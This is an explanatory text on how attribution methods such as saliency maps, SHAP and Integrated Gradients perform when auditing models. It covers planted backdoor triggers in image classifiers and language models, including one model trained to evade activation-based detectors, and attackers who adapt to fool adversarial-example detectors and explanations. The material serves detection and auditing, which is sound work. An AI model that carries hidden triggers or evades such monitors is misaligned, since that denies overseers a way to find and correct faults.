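Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the pattern through alignment, which measures how closely the gradient g resembles the image x:

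alignment = |Σ_i x_i g_i| / √(Σ_i g_i²)

For a linear classifier that has no constant term and chooses between two classes by the sign of its output, alignment equals the distance from the image to the nearest image that would get the other label. A more robust classifier of this type therefore has a map that looks more like the image.

Adding a constant breaks the connection. Consider an image with only two pixels, x = (3, 4), and the classifier f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − c:

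| Constant c | Gradient | Output | Alignment | Distance to the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 24 | (3, 4) | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The gradient matches the image perfectly in both cases, but in the second, a change 1/25 as large is enough to alter the label.

For neural networks, Etmann and colleagues prove only that a linear estimate of robustness can't exceed alignment plus some correction terms. If those terms are small, a poorly aligned map is evidence against robustness, but a well-aligned map is compatible with any level of robustness because the inequality sets no minimum. In their experiments with ResNet-50, the versions with greater median robustness had higher median alignment. On handwritten digits, alignment levelled off while robustness kept rising.

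A clean map can also come from the attribution method. SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation were designed to produce cleaner maps, and they do so for ordinary, vulnerable networks. Even a network that has become more robust can still be quite vulnerable. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples, its weights became easier to interpret and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%.

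### Twelve planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether interpretability methods could find backdoors whose triggers were known. They planted twelve in an image classifier, four of each type:

| Type of trigger | Example | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes the model answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
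| Style of the whole image | A jaguar-skin texture makes it answer "vizsla", a dog breed | 82% to 100% |
| Object naturally in the scene | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, using 100 images that already contained a patch, an advantage that an auditor may not have. They measured the correlation between each attribution map and the true area of the patch, and used an edge detector for comparison.

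Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, beat it modestly on average, but the remaining ten, including Integrated Gradients, LRP and KernelSHAP, did not.

This measure is stricter than an auditor needs. The patches covered about 8% of the image. A map that highlighted a tenth of the patch and nothing else would immediately show an auditor where to look, but its correlation with the full patch would be only 0.30. Gradient-based maps did highlight the hospital tag in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. Still, a method that does no better than an edge detector gives an auditor little reason to trust a bright area, because the patch might be bright only because it has visible edges.

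Occlusion had an advantage because covering the trigger is nearly the same as testing it. It may do worse on other defects, and Casper and colleagues warn that it struggles with very small features, very large ones and sets of features that act together. They left the style and object triggers out of this comparison, so the results don't show how well attributions would work on a trigger with no clear boundary.

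### When the trigger is not in the data

A more basic problem is that an attribution describes inputs the auditor already has. Let x stand for ordinary evidence and t for the strength of a trigger, from 0 to 1, and compare two models:

clean: f = x

backdoored: f = x + 10 · max(t − 0.5, 0)

For any input with t = 0, the models give the same output and the same gradients. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also gives the same scores for the models, as does SHAP if no background example contains the trigger. With t = 1, Integrated Gradients would correctly give the trigger a score of 5 in the backdoored model, but this requires somebody to have already supplied an input that contains the trigger.

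Collecting more clean data doesn't solve this. SHAP mixes features from different inputs, so it might assemble a trigger by accident if, for instance, the trigger consisted of two common words that rarely occur together. But an auditor can't count on that. More data is more useful for triggers such as the fork, since a large collection of ordinary photographs will contain some forks. The model's errors on those photographs would be a clue even without attributions.

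Casper and colleagues note that attributions have helped people find new failures mostly by guiding searches close to an existing input, such as searches for small changes to a text that make a language model misclassify it.

### Generating inputs

Input synthesis doesn't need examples of the trigger, because it generates new images or patches rather than explaining a given image. The software designs them to push the model towards a chosen class, and a person looks for a common theme. If the images for "cicada" keep showing forks, the model has probably learned to associate forks with that class by mistake.

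Casper and colleagues tested seven existing synthesis methods and two of their own on all twelve backdoors. They showed the results to 1,000 people, with 100 seeing each method's output and another 100 seeing the output of all nine. They asked each person to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. People did much better than that with the best methods, but no method led to an average success rate of 50%. People who saw the output of all nine did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No method reliably revealed the style triggers.

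These results are more impressive than those of the attribution methods, because the synthesis methods received no images containing the trigger. But the test was easier than a real audit. The researchers already knew which class each backdoor produced, while an auditor would have to search all 1,000 classes. Participants also chose from a list that included the correct answer. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, so natural faults may be harder to find.

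One of their new methods did find faults that nobody had planted. It searches a large collection of natural images for ones that mislead the model when placed inside another picture. For example, adding a cat to a photograph of an envelope could make a classifier label the image "carton".

### Backdoors in language models

With language models, attributions can be very good at identifying a trigger once an auditor has a suspicious prompt. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) first used a detector based on the models' internal activity, then applied attribution to the inputs it flagged. For Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both text and images, the trigger got the highest attribution score in 499 of 500 cases. In an image-retrieval task with an older model, BLIP, the trigger scored highest in 94.0% of cases, and removing it cleared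 the alert in 87.8%.

The detector is the weaker part of this procedure. On the retrieval task, it caught 92.4% of triggered inputs but flagged 9.93% of clean ones. If one input in 1,000 contained the trigger, 100,000 inputs would produce about 92 correct alerts and 9,900 false ones. Attribution would give a top-scoring word for every alert, so a reviewer would also need to check that removing the word changes the model's behaviour.

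*MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that Integrated Gradients clearly picked out a backdoor trigger when it was a word, but singled out no token when the trigger was the length of the input.

Attribution can also be applied to features inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a language model respond in French. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret, and scored each feature by multiplying its activity by its gradient. This score takes little compute and estimates the effect of switching the feature off. In the model's later layers, however, some features scored highly because they helped produce French text, even though changing them did not control the backdoor. The scores were useful for choosing which features to test, but the tests were needed to establish which ones controlled the backdoor.

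Other detectors do not score individual words. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that one such detector separated normal from triggered prompts almost perfectly for several backdoored language models. One model's backdoor was triggered by a fact about the user rather than a fixed phrase, and another model had been trained to evade detectors that read internal activity. This is among the most encouraging results for detecting backdoors, but the method flags suspicious prompts, so an auditor still needs triggered prompts to run through it.

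### Detecting adversarial examples by their attributions

An attribution may reveal an attack even if nobody can interpret the heatmap. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that occlusion scores are more spread out for adversarial images than for ordinary ones. Its detector measures this spread with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. It measures the spread for neurons inside the network as well as for the output, because an adversarial image that the model classifies with high confidence can look normal at the output.

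The table gives the share of adversarial images it caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of normal ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and the columns are three standard attacks:

| Data and network | Carlini–Wagner | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 86% | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 33% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 33% | 94% | 99% |
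| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 7% | 21% | 31% |

At a 10% false-alarm rate, the detector caught at least 88% in every case. But it had trained on examples of the same attack, which a defender may not have.

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) introduced PASA, a detector that sets its thresholds using only normal inputs. It adds random noise to an input and measures how much the model's raw class scores and the Integrated Gradients scores change. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet, at a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 99.1% of PGD examples but only 3.9% of FGSM examples with the same limit on perturbation size.

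Bhusal and colleagues also tested a simplified version of ML-LOO that was not trained on attacks. On CIFAR-10, its probability of ranking an adversarial image above a normal one was 0.51 for one network and 0.61 for another, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because this version used Integrated Gradients instead of occlusion and left out the inner layers. PASA also relies on some knowledge of attacks, since its developers chose the amount of noise that detected adversarial examples best. The choice matters because noise changed the outputs for adversarial images more than for normal ones on handwritten digits, but less on CIFAR-10.

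Other detectors use different signs of an attack. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, found that masking the highest-scoring pixels usually changes the prediction on an adversarial image but not on a normal one. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) trains a model on the SHAP scores of clean network traffic to flag traffic with unusual scores.

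### Attackers who know about the detector

A detection rate measured on standard attacks may fall once attackers adapt. The best-known case is AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition. It strengthens the neurons linked to recognisable features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and rejects a photograph if this changes the prediction. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), AmI is based on the premise that accurate predictions should rely on features people can understand.

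AmI's developers reported detection rates of 85% to 98%. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, concluded that it is not robust. AmI detected 0% of attacks that aimed at any wrong answer, even though those attacks did not take the defence into account.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) partly defend the detector in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. By changing one setting from 60 to 5, they raised its detection of Carlini's images from 0% to 100%. But they report no false-alarm rate for the new setting, and a detector that rejected every image would also reach 100%. With the default setting, they could not reproduce the original results and got rates between 19% and 66%. They matched the published figures only by tuning the setting separately for different attacks, which a defender cannot do without knowing which attack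 to expect.

Bhusal and colleagues report that PASA remained competitive when the attacker knew about it, and that attacking the prediction and the attribution together took more computation. This test is better than AmI's original evaluation, but it was still run by the method's own developers.

Attackers can also target the explanation by changing an input so that the model gets it wrong while the attribution stays much the same. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) offers a defence for models that classify many random subsets of an input's words and take a majority vote. The method divides the credit for each subset's vote equally among the words in it, counting only votes for the winning label.

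Suppose an attacker has added the word T to a text with the words A, B and C, and the model labels each of the six pairs of words, with each label counting as one vote. The model gives the wrong label to the three pairs containing T and to the pair A and B, so the wrong label wins with 4/6 of the votes. T gets a score of 0.25, A and B get 0.17 each, and C gets 0.08, which add up to the winning share of 0.67.

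The attacker can't easily keep T's score low, because subsets without T vote as they did before the attack. Any votes the attack gains must come from subsets containing T, so part of the credit for each goes to T. Wang and Jia use this to prove a minimum number of altered words that must appear among the highest-scoring ones, as long as the attacker alters only a limited number. The proof depends on the voting procedure, so it doesn't extend to LIME or SHAP scores for an ordinary model.

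## How to test an attribution before relying on it

Auditors rarely know in advance which features a model relies on, so they usually can't check an attribution against a correct answer. Instead, they can change the model or the input and check whether the scores respond as faithful scores should. A bad attribution can pass any of these tests and a good one can fail some, so auditors need to know what each result rules out.

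### Scrambling the model

The best-known test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the saliency maps before and after. A second test compares the original network's maps with those of a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. In the study, the network trained on shuffled labels memorised more than 95% of its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method's maps stay much the same in either test, they can't be showing what the original network learned.

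The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. Guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a split result. After the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, a person could still make out the bird in the photograph from the map. Yet the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, and four invented pixels are enough to show the effect:

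| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Score, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, scrambled network | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Score, scrambled network | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.24 |

A heatmap of absolute values would highlight pixels 3 and 4 in both cases, because only those pixels aren't black. It would not show that pixel 3's score has changed sign. An auditor should therefore run the test on signed scores and distrust any unsigned heatmap that traces the outline of the object.

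A pass shows only that the scores depend on the weights. Sarpong and Commey call both tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task. The plain gradient passes, but in the later tests with planted shortcuts it often highlighted a hospital tag in models that ignored the tag.

### When a good map fails and noise passes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result of comparing maps from trained and untrained networks depends on the images used. In a dataset of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit. An untrained network still responds to shapes, so its map may show the digit. A faithful map of the trained network should show the digit too, so the two maps can match even though nothing is wrong with the method.

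Yona and Greenfeld built tasks for which the maps ought to differ between trained and untrained networks. One task joined two photographs into a single picture, such as an espresso and a baboon, and based the label only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but the espresso for the network trained on the task. The plain gradient also highlighted the espresso for the trained network, and both methods passed. They conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

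Their evidence consists mostly of example maps and doesn't refute the failures found in 2018. But it suggests that auditors should run the test on their own model and images instead of relying on a published list of methods that pass. An X-ray with a hospital tag next to the lungs is more similar to the image of the espresso and the baboon than to an image of a lone digit.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports another conflict between tests. Guided backpropagation does badly in tests that scramble the model's weights. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring patches of an image and measured how far the prediction fell, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

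They argue that noise is part of the problem. The test gives higher scores to maps that change more, and a map of pure random noise changes completely every time. It therefore scores almost perfectly despite containing no information about the model. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient maps an undeserved advantage.

The other part of the explanation is that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so the lake should be dark in a faithful map both before and after scrambling. Some networks also have connections that carry a signal around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of one such network, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, which means much of a faithful map should also have stayed the same.

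Several of these researchers helped invent LRP, so they had an obvious interest in finding fault with a test on which it does poorly. But their argument about noise is mathematical and holds regardless of LRP's merits. They recommend using the test to check whether scrambling has any effect on the map, but not to rank the methods that pass.

Whether a map passes the randomization test depends on how one measures similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map seemed to fail by cosine similarity, which was still 0.963 after full randomization, but other measures showed a large change. The overlap between the highest-scoring tenth of patches before and after was 0.109, about what chance would give, and the rank correlation was negative. Cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps with no negative scores. For example, the maps (10, 11, 10) and (11, 10, 11) have a cosine similarity of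 0.996 although they rank the pixels in opposite orders. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), rank correlation was the higher measure, at about 1.00, while structural similarity was roughly 0.5.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) avoids comparing maps altogether. Its Efficient test measures how complex a map is, for example by its entropy, and asks whether complexity rises when the model becomes random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula, with C for complexity:

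score = (C_random − C_trained) / C_trained

A complexity of 2.0 for the trained model and 2.6 for the random one gives a score of 0.3. *REPEAT* (2024) explains that a high positive score is good and a negative one is a bad sign. Pure noise is equally complex for both models, so it scores about zero, which answers the objection about noise. The score still doesn't show that the map highlights the right features.

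### Deleting the highlighted words

Deletion tests leave the model alone and change the input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of benchmarks for explanations of text classifiers, defined the two scores that most researchers on text now use. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class, and r the words that the attribution highlights:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

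sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the highlighted words really drove the prediction, removing them should hurt it, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those words should preserve the prediction, so sufficiency, despite its name, should be low. Suppose a model gives the review "Dull film, awful acting" a probability of 0.95 of being negative. These are the scores for three possible attributions, with invented probabilities:

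| Highlighted | Without those words | Those words alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| dull, awful | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

The word "awful" is nearly enough by itself to produce the prediction, but removing it changes the prediction little because "dull" has much the same effect. An auditor who computed only comprehensiveness might wrongly dismiss "awful" as unimportant.

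Most attribution methods score every word, so someone has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They also compute both measures for random scores, without which the numbers are hard to interpret. Here are their results for film reviews, along with how well each method's ranking agreed with the words that people had marked as evidence (1 would be perfect):

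| Scores from | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights agreed most with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness but agreed with people barely more than random scores did. By these measures, the more plausible of the two methods was the less faithful. LIME may have had an advantage, though, because it computes its scores by deleting words, as this test does.

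A good result shows that the highlighted words together affect the output, but it is not evidence that their individual scores or ranking are correct. The test also runs the model on sentences with missing words, so missingness bias can distort the model's output, as it distorts LIME and SHAP.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious that distortion can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ResNet-50 classifies 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most of the images, and most of the original drop came from the altered images being unlike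 those the first model was trained on.

The ROAR test, short for "remove and retrain", computes an attribution for every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring pixels. It then trains a new model on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution is supposed to be. Its developers trained five networks for each setting to average out random variation between training runs.

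The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random scores at any level of removal on any of the three datasets. They didn't beat an edge detector either. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than random. Two of its variants did far better than random. One squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and the other takes the variance of those gradients.

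Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one the attribution was explaining. This is a serious problem in an audit. Suppose a chest X-ray model uses only a hospital tag, and a perfect attribution highlights only the tag. Once ROAR has covered the tag, the retrained model can learn to use the lungs or the grey patch covering the tag. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so ROAR gives the perfect attribution a bad score.

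ROAR can also give a map a better score because of its shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the model, because the filter uses only the map. Yet the blurred map scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a different smoothing filter improved the score in 74. ROAD, a later version of ROAR meant to fix some of its flaws, had the same weakness.

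They explain this by deleting half of each bird photograph in two ways, neither of which uses a model. Retrained networks still classified 71% of the birds correctly when random pixels were deleted, but only 28% when a random rectangle of the same total size was deleted. A network can fill in scattered holes from the pixels around them, but it can't recover a missing head. This may partly explain why the two successful SmoothGrad variants did so well, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these variants tended to remove whole objects.

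In Song and colleagues' smallest example, an image has two pixels and the label always equals the first. An attribution map that always ranks the first pixel higher gets the best possible ROAR score, even if the model uses only the second. A good ROAR score is therefore evidence that the highlighted pixels carry information about the label, but not that the audited model uses that information.

### When methods disagree

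Many analysts run several attribution methods and compare the results. Of 25 data scientists interviewed by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 22 almost always did this, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. They paid little attention to differences in the size of scores, which they thought were not comparable between methods.

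Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Suppose two methods give these top three features for a refused loan applicant:

| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt (−) | Debt (−) |
| 2 | Income (−) | Neighbourhood (+) |
| 3 | Neighbourhood (−) | Income (−) |

Feature agreement is the share of top features that both methods include, which is 3/3 here. Rank agreement also requires a feature to have the same position in both rankings. Only debt does, so rank agreement is 1/3. Sign agreement requires a shared feature to have the same sign in both, and is 2/3 because the methods disagree on the sign of neighbourhood. For an audit of unequal treatment, that disagreement matters more than the perfect feature agreement.

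For a neural network trained on the COMPAS criminal risk data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of attribution methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored superpixels or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over superpixels, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over single pixels.

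Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, while Integrated Gradients describes the whole path from a baseline to the input, so both can be correct even when they differ. Disagreement is a warning when the methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity, such as two SHAP estimators with the same background data. The auditor should then increase the number of samples to check whether the estimates converge before looking for a deeper cause.

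Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on credit data and treats agreement between them as evidence that a finding isn't an artefact of one technique, but warns that agreement doesn't prove the learned relationship correct or causal. Methods can also agree because they share a fault. LIME and KernelSHAP both paint over superpixels, so missingness bias could lead both to highlight the same wrong patch.

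*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) has a good example of explanations that agree without revealing much about the models. It applied LIME to 27 models from two families that predicted wine quality about equally well. LIME ranked the same feature first for virtually every model and every wine, whereas SHAP preserved some variation between the models. The study also perturbed features to see whether the models responded as the explanations implied. For both LIME and SHAP, the response did not match the explanation in about 14% of the comparisons that the test could assess.

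### Preferences for certain words and positions

An attribution method may favour some words or places in a text regardless of what the model does. Kamp, Bakker and Blok measured these preferences in *Explanation Bias is a Product* (December 2025). They trained two language models, BERT and ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. In one dataset, the sequences contained only full stops and commas. The models performed at chance level on new sequences because there was nothing to learn.

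Kamp and colleagues then recorded which token got the highest score in each test sequence. Without any preference, the winners should be spread evenly over the 20 positions. The table gives the distance from an even spread for the sequences of full stops and commas, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1:

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
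| Integrated Gradients, average gradient only | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |

In ModernBERT, the plain gradient gave much higher scores to tokens at the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients scored positions more evenly but gave full stops higher scores than commas. Across all three artificial datasets, attributions for ModernBERT were usually less biased towards particular positions than those for BERT but more biased towards particular tokens, so choosing the newer model didn't eliminate the bias.

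The researchers also used a real task, detecting statements about cause and effect, on which both models were almost perfect. Each text contained three sentences of the same kind, and the dataset included them in all six orders, so no position should have received more credit than another. Attributions for BERT still leaned slightly towards the last sentence.

Some of the preference may come from the models. A network that has learned nothing useful could still be slightly more sensitive to the first token than to the others, and the gradient would correctly reflect that. But the methods showed different preferences on the same networks, so part of the pattern must come from the choice of method.

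Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not detect any of this. On the one artificial dataset for which Kamp and colleagues report them, all the scores lay between −0.07 and 0.01, and they did not identify the plain gradient as the most biased method. Deletion tests measure changes in the output, and the output of these models hardly changed whichever token was deleted, so a biased ranking and an unbiased one both score about zero. The near-zero scores did correctly indicate that the models weren't relying on any token, so the two measures are more useful here for checking the model than for checking the attribution.

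In a real application, an auditor can look for a position preference by reordering the input. If the applicant's address gets a high score on the first line of a loan file and a low one on the fifth, while the model's answer stays the same, the score partly reflects where the address appears.

### Whether readers notice a faulty model

To be useful, even a faithful attribution has to change somebody's mind. The largest test of this in medicine is a randomized experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model, and others with predictions from a model that the researchers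 had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy by this many percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
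| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Showing clinicians heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). A useful benefit is still possible, but the result makes it very unlikely that heatmaps alone are enough to protect patients from a model like this one.

A newer experiment suggests that explanations that highlight part of an image can make people trust advice too readily. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians simulated AI advice on chest X-rays and randomly assigned each to see either highlighted regions of the X-ray or a comparison with typical examples of the disease. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw highlighted regions were right 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for the others. When it was wrong,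 the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Physicians who saw highlighted regions also took less time to decide to follow the advice, whether or not it was correct.

The study had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can compare two kinds of explanation but can't measure the effect of having one. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, which found that supposedly interpretable models could leave people less able to detect and correct mistakes.

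These participants were judging individual cases, usually assuming the model was sound, whereas an auditor has more time and is looking for faults. But the participants in the earlier study of dog-breed classifiers were evaluating a model, and although saliency maps made them hesitate, most did not reject it. An audit report should therefore state the measured effect of the suspected cue rather than leave readers to infer it from heatmaps.

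### A chest X-ray model and a hospital tag

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. An auditor learns that many of the training images of pneumonia came from one clinic, which stamps a white tag in the corner of its films. The numbers below are invented, but the steps would be the same in a real audit.

The auditor first writes down the falsifiable hypothesis that adding the tag to an X-ray raises the predicted probability of pneumonia by at least 0.05 on average. She also chooses the test images, the attribution method and its baseline, and the area that counts as the tag in advance, so that she can't keep trying methods until one highlights the tag.

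Next she computes attributions for the same X-rays with and without the tag. She uses Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, which suits a white tag. For comparison, she trains a clean model on data in which the tag is equally common among patients with and without pneumonia. A model that had never seen a tag would be a worse comparison, since an unfamiliar mark might disturb it. She also runs an edge detector on the tagged images:

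| | Share of all scores, ignoring signs | Sum of signed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Audited model, tag present | 18% | +0.21 |
| Audited model, tag absent | 2% | 0.00 |
| Clean model, tag present | 9% | +0.02 |
| Edge detector, tag present | 8% | none |

From the first two rows, the auditor can conclude that the method attributes an increase in this model's output to the tag, relative to a black corner. The rows don't yet show a learned shortcut, because attributions also highlight tags in models that have learned nothing from them. The results for the clean model and the edge detector suggest that about half of the 18% would appear without a shortcut, because the tag is bright and has sharp edges. The signed sum is a stronger clue because it is ten times larger in the audited model. The auditor can also scramble the audited model's weights and recompute the map. If the tag's score stayed at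 +0.21, she would have to discard the attribution.

Next, the auditor runs the counterfactual test. Pasting the tag onto 200 untagged X-rays of healthy patients raises the average predicted probability from 0.12 to 0.34. A blank white label of the same size raises it only to 0.13, so the effect isn't due to covering the corner or to brightness alone. Painting out the tag on X-rays that originally had it lowers the average from 0.81 to 0.60. The auditor can state that this model's output depends on the tag, and can say how much it changes on images like these. An auditor who already suspected the tag could have started with this test, which needs only the model's outputs.

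If pasting the tag had changed nothing, she could have dropped the hypothesis for this tag on these images, however strongly the heatmap highlighted the corner. But the model might still recognise the clinic by the contrast of its films, which pasting a tag doesn't reproduce.

All of this applies to one trained model. If the hospital plans to update it, the auditor should retrain it with different random seeds and repeat the counterfactual test, because retraining can change what a model relies on even when its predictions look the same. If the tag's effect exceeds 0.05 in nine of ten retrained models, the fault probably lies in the data or the training procedure, and choosing another seed won't reliably fix it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) warns that attributions also differ between types of model that make the same predictions, so the result may not hold if the developer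 switches to a different type.

What remains is to find out how much harm the tag does. The auditor assembles a test set in which it is equally common among patients with and without pneumonia, and compares accuracy there with accuracy on the original test data:

| Model | Original test data | Tag uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Audited | 91% | 78% |
| Clean | 86% | 86% |

The clean model scored 86% on both sets, which indicates that the second set is not simply harder. The audited model's accuracy fell by 13 points. Together with the counterfactual test, this shows that relying on the tag makes the model less accurate where the tag carries no information about disease. The audited model scores higher than the clean one on the original data, so a hospital that compared them only on that data would buy the wrong model.

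## How an attribution differs from certification

The auditor in the last example measured the tag's effect on a few hundred X-rays, so the model could behave differently on an X-ray she never tried. A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a specified, limited set, including inputs nobody has tested.

### Proving that a decision cannot change

The most common certificates concern robustness. For an input x and a distance ε, a robustness certificate proves that:

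decision(x′) = decision(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

The simplest proofs use intervals. Suppose a model approves an applicant when x₁ − x₂ exceeds 0.5, and the applicant is at (1, 0). If each feature can move by up to 0.2, x₁ lies in [0.8, 1.2] and x₂ in [−0.2, 0.2], so the difference lies in [0.6, 1.4]. All of these values exceed 0.5, which proves approval for infinitely many inputs at once. If each feature can move by up to 0.3, the difference lies in [0.4, 1.6] and the proof fails. Here the failure reflects a real weakness, because the model rejects an applicant at (0.7, 0.3).

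An attribution for the same applicant provides none of this information. With a baseline of (0, 0), SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 would leave these scores unchanged, but the proof would then fail at ε = 0.1.

Interval proofs can also fail when the property is true. A network might compute x₁ − x₂ in a roundabout way, as (x₁ + x₂) − 2x₂. With each feature free to move by 0.2, the first term lies in [0.6, 1.4] and the second in [−0.4, 0.4], so interval arithmetic puts the difference in [0.2, 1.8]. This range is too wide because it combines the lowest first term with the highest second term, and no single value of x₂ produces both. Splitting the range of x₂ into pieces repairs the proof:

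| Range of x₂ | Lowest x₁ + x₂ | Highest 2x₂ | Lower bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
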